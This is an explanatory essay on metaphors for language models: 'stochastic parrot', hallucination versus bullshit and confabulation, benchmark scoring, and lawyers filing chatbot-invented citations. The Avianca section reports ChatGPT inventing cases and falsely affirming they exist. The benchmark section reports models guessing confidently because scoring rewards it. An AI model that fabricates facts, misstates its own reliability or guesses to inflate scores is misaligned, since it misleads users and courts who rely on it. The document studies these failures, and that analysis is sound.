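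In its annual vote in January 2024, the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as the AI-related word of 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "LLM". Companies and products adopted the name, and by 2025 other researchers had cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper that coined the term, more than 8,000 times.

According to Bender, people who were heavily invested in AI heard the phrase as an insult to the technology, and then others began using it to insult one another. She considers it an accurate description of a language model but dehumanising when applied to a person. She also regrets that the noun brings to mind a real bird, which "undoubtedly" has an inner life of some kind, and says the verb "to parrot" is a better source for the metaphor. Robert Farrow, one of her interviewers, worried that the image could even give the software too much credit by suggesting it is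 as aware as a parrot.

By 2026 people were applying the phrase "stochastic parrot" to all kinds of AI, often as shorthand for complaints about energy use, copyright and the power of large companies. In one respect this returned the phrase to the 2021 paper, which is mostly about costs and harms rather than understanding.

### What the authors say in 2026

Bender and Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, each published a clarification in 2026. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender writes that the phrase is a description, not an argument or a testable hypothesis. Mitchell writes in *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot* that the phrase refers to language models, not "AI".

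Mitchell's distinction clears up much of the confusion. Bender's encyclopedia article lists some of the things called AI, including programs that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves or match photographs of faces. The phrase "stochastic parrot" was never meant for these programs. It also does not fit a whole chatbot product, because the language model is only one part of it.

Bender's clarification is only partly convincing. Nobody can test a nickname, but a description can be inaccurate, and hers came with claims researchers can investigate, including whether a model's text draws on "any model of the world."

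Gebru defended the phrase in an October 2026 interview with the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁*. She said that developers had added many fancy things to the raw models of GPT-3's day without changing the underlying mechanism, so people can't rely on the output even when it is true. Her interviewer had brought up press reports that an AI system used by the US military wrongly identified an ordinary merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and that an officer discovered the error just before a planned boarding. Gebru called this an excellent example of a stochastic parrot. The case shows that such a system can invent a fact where the consequences could be terrible, but a single case can't show how often that happens.

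### The critics' case

Many people use the phrase as a prediction, which gives critics a good answer to the claim that it is only a description. Someone who calls a chatbot "just a stochastic parrot" usually means that it can't really do mathematics, write original software or solve a problem that nobody has solved before. Bender and her co-authors encouraged this reading. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) says that language models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form, and that they may "cheat" their way through tests of understanding. The octopus thought experiment also describes a task that such a system will fail.

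The phrase "stochastic parrot" has failed as a prediction about ability. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which a system that could only recombine its training text without regard to meaning should not have been able to do.

Bender suggests that when models are reported to reason, they are outputting likely words that the people testing them interpret as reasoning. This had real support in 2021, when "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited studies in which researchers removed superficial cues from test questions and showed that the models had been relying on them. The explanation does not work for a proof that a computer program has checked line by line, because the check does not depend on a person's interpretation.

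Supporters can still argue that the phrase never predicted anything, but then they can't use it as a reason to expect a model to fail at any particular task. *Contra Literacy-Laundering* (Guest, 2026) defends a version that accepts this limit. It criticises both people who invoke the parrot to puncture hype and people who drop their objections whenever models improve. On this view, the issue is in what sense language models work and who bears the burdens, rather than whether they work at all.

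### Meaning, novelty and accountability

The prediction about ability failed, but that doesn't settle the phrase's other claims. Whether a model's text has meaning depends partly on how one defines the word. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, as Bender and Koller hold, a model that has only been pre-trained probably produces none, however good its answers are. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who went through the paper's definition line by line, accepts this part. He has more trouble with the claim that the text isn't grounded in any model of the reader, because companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which adapts the text to an imagined reader.

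The claim that language models have no model of the world is too strong. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the discs from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The experiment shows that training on sequences alone can produce a working model of what generated them. But Othello is a tiny world with fixed rules, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot has an accurate picture of medicine.

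The two sides of the debate over novelty often address different claims. *My case against Stochastic Parrots*, an online essay, objects that language models clearly produce text that is more than a recombination of their inputs. Bender says she never meant verbatim repetition and that "stochastic" is there to rule it out. Whether models only recombine their inputs depends largely on the size of the pieces they supposedly stitch together. The claim is false of most chatbot text if the pieces are long passages, but true of everything anyone has ever typed if they are single tokens. Models do sometimes repeat their training data, and the parrots paper cites work that extracted people's personal details from one, but occasional copying doesn't show that a model can do nothing else.

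The claim about accountability has held up best. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that synthetic text can enter a conversation "without any person or entity being accountable for it". A footnote proposes distinguishing communicative intent from mere control over a model's style or topic by asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Improving the model doesn't settle that question. If a chatbot gives parents the right dose of fever syrup 999 times out of 1,000, it is still unclear who is accountable for the wrong one.

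Unlike a lack of understanding, a lack of accountability can be fixed without changing the model. A pharmacy could guarantee every dose its chatbot recommends, or a legislature could make the pharmacy liable. The parrot analogy does little to suggest such remedies and may obscure them. Nobody blames a parrot for slander, so a listener could conclude that nobody is to blame for a chatbot's slander either. Gebru rejects that conclusion. She told 澎湃新闻 that she worries about companies saying "the chatbot said it, I didn't" after one tells a child something dangerous. In the merchant ship case, she would hold responsible both a company that promotes an error-prone product for an unsuitable use and the people who act on the product's reports without checking them.

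### Can anyone repair a parrot?

The phrase implies that errors are part of how a language model normally works and that no update will remove their cause. Bender's reasoning is that a model always works from what the next word is likely to be, and if the result is true or useful, "that's by chance".

Saying that a language model is right "by chance" can mean that its training isn't designed to produce true statements, or that its answers are no better than luck. The first is a reasonable account of pre-training, though less so of post-training that rewards correct answers. The second is false, and it doesn't follow from the first. Understanding may well help to prevent errors, but a system can be reliable without it. A pocket calculator is almost never wrong, though it understands nothing about arithmetic. Nor does understanding rule out mistakes, since a pharmacist who understands medicines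 sometimes misreads a label when tired.

So updates can lower the error rate even if they never supply understanding. Suppose one version of the pharmacy's chatbot gets 10 doses in 100 wrong, and the next gets 1 in 100 wrong. Both could be stochastic parrots by the 2021 definition, yet the second would give a tenth as many children the wrong dose. Similarly, Salvaggio grants that a model with access to a live timetable is more useful because it can confirm whether a train has left, but he thinks little has changed at the level of meaning, because the timetable reaches the model as more text. Even if he is right, passengers get more accurate answers about their trains.

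Bender turned the comparison into advice in the title of a 2024 lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*. The advice is sensible for the father, who cannot check a dose, but less so for a programmer who can test a suggested line of code. Both get the same warning because the phrase "stochastic parrot" contains no information about how often a system fails or how easily someone can check its answers.

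"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was more hopeful about fixing the problems it describes than its title suggests. It recommended collecting only as much data as a team can document, choosing that data with care, and considering how a project might go wrong before starting it. It also raised the possibility of watermarking synthetic text so that it could be detected. These measures would reduce bias and deception without requiring models to understand language, but they spread much less widely than the parrot analogy.

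### The parrot before lawmakers

Although "stochastic parrot" is a famous phrase, it has few documented uses in testimony, policy briefings and court rulings. Maas's review lists it next to autocomplete, but that isn't evidence that the phrase persuaded anyone in government.

Mitchell, a coauthor of the stochastic parrots paper, submitted written testimony, *Oversight of AI*, to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 (Mitchell, 2024). Its headings cover how a model's inputs relate to its outputs, how to measure data and systems rigorously, and what companies should foresee and disclose. These topics would be just as important if models understood language.

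Gebru believes the phrase now counts against its authors in Washington. She says some AI companies and their allies tell legislators to stop listening to people who talk about stochastic parrots, because the models have long since changed. She named no company or legislator, and she is a party to the dispute. If companies do make this argument, it is a good one against the prediction that models will never be able to do much, but it doesn't address Mitchell's questions about testing and disclosure, or the question of who is liable when a chatbot gets a dose wrong.

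## Errors as hallucination, bullshit or exam guessing

While "autocomplete" and "parrot" describe a language model as a whole, "hallucination" describes only its errors, fluent false statements such as the obituary ChatGPT attributed to The Guardian. The word is now so common that people rarely notice the comparison in it. People who hallucinate perceive the world correctly most of the time but sometimes see things that are not there. An illness or a drug causes these episodes, a doctor may be able to stop them, and the patient is not to blame. Someone who applies this comparison to a chatbot will infer that it is usually accurate and that engineers will eventually eliminate its errors.

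### From blurred faces to chatbots

In image research, "hallucination" described a desirable result. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade's "Hallucinating Faces" (2000) described a program that added plausible detail to low-resolution pictures of people. Researchers in machine translation and automatic summarising later used the word to criticise output that the original text did not support. ChatGPT brought the term to the public. The New York Times ran an article called "When A.I. Chatbots Hallucinate" in May 2023, and Cambridge Dictionary made the term its word of the year, as *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* mentions.

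Some people in the industry still see a virtue in it. At Davos in January 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, who later became head of Microsoft's AI division, said that a database returns much the same information each time, while a language model may answer one question in several slightly different ways. He said he thinks of this "more as creativity" (World Economic Forum, 2024), which implies that there is nothing to repair. That may suit a novelist, but the father asking about fever syrup needs the same correct dose every time.

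### Bullshit, lies and confabulation

In 2024 the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. A liar tries to make the listener believe something false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Their Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* uses Macbeth to explain the contrast with hallucination. Macbeth normally sees what is really there, but his perception fails when he sees a floating dagger. They argue that a language model has no such perception that could fail. It produces true and false sentences by the same process, so "it's bullshitting even when it says true things".

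The word used for these errors affects which fix looks sensible. If a chatbot hallucinates, the obvious fix is to connect it to real sources. The philosophers thought this would do little, because the model would use the sources only to make its text more convincing, and they reported that early attempts had worked poorly. Later evidence is against them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which access to search reduced false statements but did not eliminate them.

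*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply on a Springer Nature site, also objects to the concept, arguing that Frankfurt was describing agents and a language model is not one. The philosophers had anticipated this objection by distinguishing two kinds of bullshit. "Soft" bullshit is text produced without concern for truth and requires no intention, while "hard" bullshit is an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. A rock is also indifferent to truth, but unlike a chatbot it doesn't produce sentences that look like assertions. The soft definition lets the word apply to chatbots but makes it less informative, since a soft bullshitter could be right 99% of the time.

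Evidence also suggests that models contain more information about truth than the philosophers suppose. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) examined cases in which a model gave a wrong answer and then invented facts to justify it. When asked about those mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them and GPT-4 87%, so the models had often produced claims they could identify as false.

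That finding gives the word "lying" at most limited support. The programmer Simon Willison defended the word as a public warning in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (2023), while agreeing that a model has no intentions. He thought a new user would learn more from "ChatGPT will lie to you" than from an explanation of why "hallucination" and "confabulation" are imperfect terms. The warning encourages people to check what they read. But a liar knows the truth, so a listener may conclude that the model knows the right answer and that firm questioning will bring it out. Zhang and colleagues' results show that a second question sometimes helps, but it cannot help when the model never learned the fact.

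The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, uses the more clinical word "confabulation" for confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. It calls confabulation "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". A footnote reports the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" give human traits to machines. "Confabulation" has much the same problem, since psychiatrists use it for patients who fill gaps in their memory with things they believe. Still, language models do something closer to filling a gap with plausible content than to perceiving something that isn't there.

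Some researchers use "confabulation" more narrowly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* defines it as answering without enough knowledge, so that the answers change arbitrarily when the question is repeated. A practical test is therefore to ask several times and distrust answers that vary. This test would miss an error that the model had learned and repeated consistently, such as a wrong dose. In a draft standard, the security certifier HITRUST makes a different distinction, treating confabulation as almost always unwanted and hallucination as often a feature. Two companies could therefore promise to reduce "hallucination" and mean different things.

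### Students who guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of the four from OpenAI, compare a language model to a student taking an exam. A student who doesn't know an answer may guess on a multiple-choice paper or bluff in an essay. Kalai and colleagues blame this on marking that gives no credit for a blank. Hicks, Humphries and Slater use a similar student, one who hasn't done the reading, as an example of a bullshitter, but they blame the student's indifference to truth.

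Suppose a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that has probability p of being right has an expected score of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

When a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never scores lower than admitting uncertainty. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the other gave only partial credit.

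Benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose data, training methods and which model to release. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows how the scores can mislead developers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. Deducting just 0.05 points for each error would reverse the order.

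The proposed remedy is to tell the model, as part of each question, how much an error will cost. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t, deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and gives 0 for "I don't know". The expected score of an answer becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering is better than saying "I don't know" only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A guess that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so "I don't know" is better. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so answering is better. If a pharmacy judged that the harm from one wrong dose equaled the benefit of 99 right ones, it would set t at 0.99.

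The authors tried this out in a revised version for Nature. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to four leading models of late 2025, with and without a simple safeguard. Under the safeguard, the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, the system declines to answer. These are the results when the questions did not mention any penalty, with the share of wrong answers worked out from the published scores:

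| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about a third of Claude's wrong answers and two thirds of the other models', but it also removed some correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how the examiner would mark answers, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty the researchers tried, including zero.

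However, stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious. They declined more questions as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four scored below zero when an error lost 3 or 9 points. A program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. The student analogy is too generous here because it suggests someone who knows when he is guessing and would stop if the marking changed. The experiment shows that the current marking discourages at least one measure that works, but not that chatbots would make fewer errors if the whole industry adopted the new marking.

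### Why some facts go wrong

Exam marking may explain why false statements survive post-training, but they first arise in pre-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training would produce them even from error-free text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times, but birthdays follow no pattern. In ordinary text, "She was born on" nearly always leads to a date, so a model trained to imitate that text will supply one. If the woman's birthday was not in the training text, the model has to guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

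Their proof compares writing statements with the simpler job of judging them. The judge sees an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors and has to tell them apart. Any language model can do this job by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The theorem then connects the two tasks:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of possible errors, so for birthdays the fraction is small. To find δ, take the statements the model rates as likely, and compare how often they occur in its own output and in the training text. Pre-training pushes this difference towards zero. What remains is that a model which can't tell true birthdays from false ones must also write false ones.

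The theory predicts that models will make more errors on facts that rarely appear in their training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should seldom miss Einstein's birthday or the capital of France, which appear many times. For the same reason, it may be more likely to get the dose of a rare drug wrong than the standard dose of a common one.

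Other errors don't come from missing facts. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models receive text as tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. People call both kinds of error hallucinations, but a database would fix only factual errors such as wrong birthdays.

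### Inevitable in principle, reducible in practice

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier version of the birthday argument, is one of several proofs that seem to show nobody can ever eliminate hallucination. It applies to models fresh from pre-training, but not necessarily to the chatbots people use. "Calibrated" normally means that someone's confidence matches how often they are right, but in this proof it means roughly that the model's output has the same statistics as its training text. Pre-training aims for that match, and post-training can deliberately break it, for example by making "I don't know" far more common than it is on the web.

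Other results show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Developers can adjust the balance between these two failures.

The most sweeping proof, by Ziwei Xu and colleagues in 2024, uses the theory of computation. For any program that answers every question, a mathematician can define a task in which the correct answer always differs from the program's output. No program can therefore be right about every possible task. But the proof does not establish how often anyone would ask such a question. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title. Suppose a system fails on an endless list of questions, and people ask the first once in 2 million queries, the next once in 4 million, the next once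 in 8 million and so on. The system then gives a wrong answer only once in a million queries.

Kalai and colleagues offer a simpler counterexample. A program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates, but it is of little use to most people. Hallucination is therefore inevitable only for systems that must answer every question. The practical choice is how many questions a system should leave unanswered to avoid false answers. A pharmacy could limit its chatbot to 200 common medicines with checked doses and send every other question to a pharmacist.

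Declining to answer works only if something detects that the answer is doubtful, and no confidence threshold will stop a wrong dose that the model is highly confident in. So the counterexample shows that the proofs don't rule out a system that never hallucinates, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one that also answers most of the questions people ask.

### Forecasts and measurements

In June 2023, a professor in Delhi asked Sam Altman what he intended to do about ChatGPT's invented recipes. Altman expected the problem to be in "a much, much better place" within "a year and a half, two years", when "we won't still talk about these" (Fortune, 2023). Suleyman predicted on Twitter the same month that hallucinations would be largely gone by 2025. The following April, a former Google researcher made a similar forecast in Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024).

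Altman's two years ended in June 2025. That September, OpenAI described hallucinations as "stubbornly hard to fully solve". The four models in the Nature experiment, all from later that year or shortly before, still got between 28% and 47% of SimpleQA's questions wrong. Suleyman had already become more cautious. In *Agents of action*, which looked ahead to 2025, he expected enormous progress but called the problem "still a critical blocker". The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed* reports that he thought consistent results would take two more generations of models.

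Measurements from 2026 show large progress but also a remaining problem. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions in fields including health, law and software. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and models lose nothing for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0 in November 2025. The best score among the following spring's models was 33, and the firm later recorded 44 for GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and Gemini 4 Carbon still scored 54 on the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

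The same ranking shows why it matters whether a model declines to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which means it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave no complete answer to the rest. An exam that counted only correct answers would put Claude first. For a parent asking about medicines, Gemini's results would be safer if a pharmacist was available to answer the remaining questions.

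Readers also need to know what a "hallucination rate" is a percentage of. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right. Claude's rate is about 69% by that definition, though only 22% of all its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October, at 4%. The tiny model MiniCPM5-1B came first in an earlier ranking with 1%, which it could achieve by declining to answer nearly everything it didn't know.

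These tests use hard questions, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often models err in ordinary conversation. In a small test of a more everyday request, the software researcher Martin Monperrus asked various models about his own life. Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors in February 2026, while GPT-5.1, from November 2025, got two facts wrong. One biography can't establish an error rate, but it shows that results differ between models of similar age. Altman was right that the problem would shrink a great deal but wrong that people would stop talking about it. Suleyman's 2023 date has passed, and the problem remains.

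### Does the word hide who is to blame?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to "hallucination" partly because it implies that the program is an agent, which may shift blame away from its users and programmers. The worry is reasonable, since the word draws attention to the machine's condition rather than to the company that released it. But "bullshit" has the same weakness, because bullshitting is something a speaker does and is usually the speaker's fault. They try to avoid this by calling ChatGPT a "bullshit machine", which at least prompts readers to ask who built it and who switched it on.

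Their Scientific American essay gives no case in which the word "hallucination" changed who was held responsible, and only experiments could show whether it changes whom readers blame. The legal disputes so far offer little support for the idea that the word shifts responsibility. Walters and Starbuck sued companies, and judges have punished lawyers, not ChatGPT, for filing citations it invented. OpenAI did benefit in the Walters case because the reader knew that ChatGPT makes things up, but the word "bullshit" would have helped the company at least as much.

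The exam analogy is more helpful because it identifies decisions that people can change: how to mark a test and which model to release based on the results. It is also convenient for OpenAI, since it spreads responsibility over everyone who designs or uses benchmarks. But a developer need not wait for the rest of the field. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though, by the company's own figures, it is slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and it gives about a third as many wrong answers.

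## AI as a search engine and as an intern

In June 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had to explain to a federal judge why he had written a brief that relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before this case, and said he had "falsely assumed" that it was "like a super search engine".

A search engine finds documents other people have written. It may return an outdated document, the wrong one or none, but whatever it returns exists. Anyone who thinks of a chatbot this way will infer that its worst failure is to miss something. People who compare it to an intern or a junior lawyer expect mistakes, and infer that someone senior has to look for them.

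### Mata v. Avianca

Schwartz's client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that gives injured air passengers two years to sue. Schwartz hoped to show that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that deadline. He had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases.

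In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) recounts that Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that" the limitations period had been paused, and got a general answer that cited no cases. When he then made requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", ChatGPT invented cases. A search engine can return no results for such a request, but a language model generates likely text, and the likely text after a request for cases is a list of cases, whether or not real ones exist.

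The comparison also misled Schwartz once there were signs of trouble. He couldn't find the full text of one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and Avianca's lawyers couldn't find most of the cases either. "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere," he remembered thinking, and he supposed that it might be unpublished or hard to get. That would be a reasonable guess about a search engine, because a document missing from one collection may well be in another. But if a text generator cites a case that nobody can find, the case probably doesn't exist. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that he could find it on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. By his own account, when the judge threatened sanctions, he concluded that there must be "a major flaw with the search aspects" of the program.

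Reading the *Varghese* text closely might have stopped him, because it begins with a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

Schwartz had an interest in seeming confused rather than dishonest, and Castel did not believe everything he said. Castel found that Schwartz and Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the brief, had both acted in bad faith, and said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's first challenge. The search-engine belief therefore explains fairly well how invented cases got into the brief, but not why the two lawyers stood by them for another two months. Castel ordered the two men and their firm to pay a combined $5,000 and to write to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

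Michael Cohen, a disbarred lawyer, made the same comparison as Schwartz later that year. He admitted giving his own lawyer invented cases from Google Bard, which he had taken for "a supercharged search engine". The D.C. Bar, the lawyers' association in Washington, described both incidents in *Ethics Opinion 388*, published in April 2024, and told its members that generative AI products "are not search engines".

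That correction has since become too simple. Many chatbots now search the web, and legal research products retrieve real cases before the model writes its answer. Retrieval makes errors rarer, but the model can still describe the retrieved text wrongly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that such legal products hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Their tests predate today's models, so the figures don't tell us how often current products hallucinate, but they do show that access to real cases did not prevent hallucinations. The *Varghese* text had errors of this kind too. Some of the decisions it cited were real, with correct names and references, but did not contain the words it quoted or support the point it made, so a lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would miss the errors.

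### Counting invented citations

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court decisions about invented material because he could find little data on how common it was. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported that Charlotin had logged 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026. He had logged 462 in the first quarter of that year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that date. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

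Charlotin's count in *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. Decisions also come some time after the filings they concern, and he may still add cases to the latest quarters. Clio, which sells software to law firms, calculates in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* that there was one documented case for every 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023. This ratio is reassuring about the courts but is weak evidence of chatbots' reliability, because the 41,000 include cases in which nobody used one.

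Most of the people responsible were representing themselves. Vaquill, a legal data company, analysed the American entries in the database on 12 October 2026 and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Among the 158 lawyer entries that list a dollar amount, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though these amounts include both fines and opponents' legal fees. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer entries, about one in five. Some other entries record nothing worse than a warning.

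Individual penalties can be much heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. An Ontario lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called the highest such figure in Canada. In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer for using AI, according to Jacqueline So's *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (2026).

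Judges have often tied the penalty to what the lawyer did after someone found the fakes. Vaquill describes a 2023 Colorado case in which a lawyer, Crabill, noticed the problem before a hearing, kept quiet, and then falsely blamed a legal intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and served 90 days of it. The excuse would not have cleared him even if it had been true, because a lawyer has to supervise an intern's work.

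### Where the intern came from

The best-known source of the intern comparison is Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. In December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, he told National Public Radio that using it was like chatting with an "omniscient, eager-to-please intern who sometimes lies to you". He developed the idea in a 2023 newsletter essay on how to bring an AI intern into one's work, and in his 2024 book *Co-Intelligence*. He meant the comparison to encourage people as well as warn them. People who give up on a computer program after one absurd answer might persevere with a beginner, learn which tasks suit it and check its work on the others.

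Professional bodies found the intern comparison useful because they already had rules about beginners. The D.C. Bar quotes Mollick's line to explain why ChatGPT invented cases for Schwartz, and adds its own warning that generative AI can be "an untrustworthy and incompetent legal assistant". According to a critique by the law firm FRB Law, *When Ethics Opinions Play Catch-Up*, the New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2024-5 has lawyers supervise AI as they would a junior associate. Clio likewise argues that the duty to supervise covers AI for the same reason that it covers "a typist or a junior associate".

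The Florida Bar was more careful. Its Opinion 24-1, from January 2024, acknowledges that the state's rule defines a nonlawyer assistant as "a person", and uses many of the standards for such assistants as guidance on AI without having to call the software one.

Courts have used these comparisons to describe the lawyer's duties, not the technology. Castel opened his order by listing the help that good lawyers properly use, including junior lawyers and law students alongside Westlaw and LexisNexis. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment about false citations in two cases, the High Court in London held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources. It called this duty "no different" from that of a lawyer who relies on a trainee solicitor, a pupil barrister or an internet search. Because the duty is the same in each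 case, the judges didn't need to decide whether a chatbot is more like a trainee or a search engine.

### Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct for lawyers that most states have adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies those rules to generative AI and is the main national guidance on the subject. It covers competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, honesty towards courts, supervision and fees.

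The duties of supervision in Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 concern people. Managers must set clear policies on when the firm's staff may use generative AI. Supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts, including training, to ensure that the lawyers and other staff under them meet their professional obligations when they use it. Rule 5.3 also covers outside services, such as a company that scans documents or stores them online. Like the intern comparison, the opinion makes a senior person answer for work that someone or something else produced, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the software resembling a junior lawyer.

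The difference affects how much checking seems necessary. A partner who has watched an intern do good work for three months will reasonably check less in the fourth, because the intern is the same person with the same habits. Under the ABA's Opinion 512, the right amount of review depends on the tool and the task, and good experience with a tool can justify less review. In its example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a small set of contracts need not read every contract in a much larger set.

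National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues that past experience is an unstable basis for trust when the tools keep changing. A developer can replace the model behind a product overnight without changing the product's name or interface. This is a good objection, but it applies only to old tests. A firm that retests after each change, on a sample of the documents it is about to process, has better evidence than a partner's impression of an intern.

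### Strengths and limits of the comparison

The intern comparison correctly conveys the most important practical point, that a chatbot is useful but fallible and its work needs review. A lawyer who had thought of ChatGPT this way would have looked up the cases before filing them. Unlike "stochastic parrot", the comparison also gives people guidance on what to do.

The intern analogy is less helpful for deciding where to look for mistakes. In people, one skill is decent evidence of another. An intern who cites cases in the usual form, complete with docket numbers and the names of real judges, has probably also read the decisions. ChatGPT gave Schwartz all of these details but invented the decisions. The D.C. Bar cites an early study in which Stanford researchers asked three general models of the time more than 200,000 legal questions. On questions about a court's core ruling, the models hallucinated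 at least 75% of the time. A law student who could cite cases so convincingly would be very unlikely to do that badly.

Mollick calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier". In a 2023 experiment he ran with colleagues, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. Those who had it worked faster and better on tasks within its abilities. On a task designed to be just beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Today's models can do much more, so that task is no longer a good example, but a supervisor still can't tell from an excellent first page whether the second is sound.

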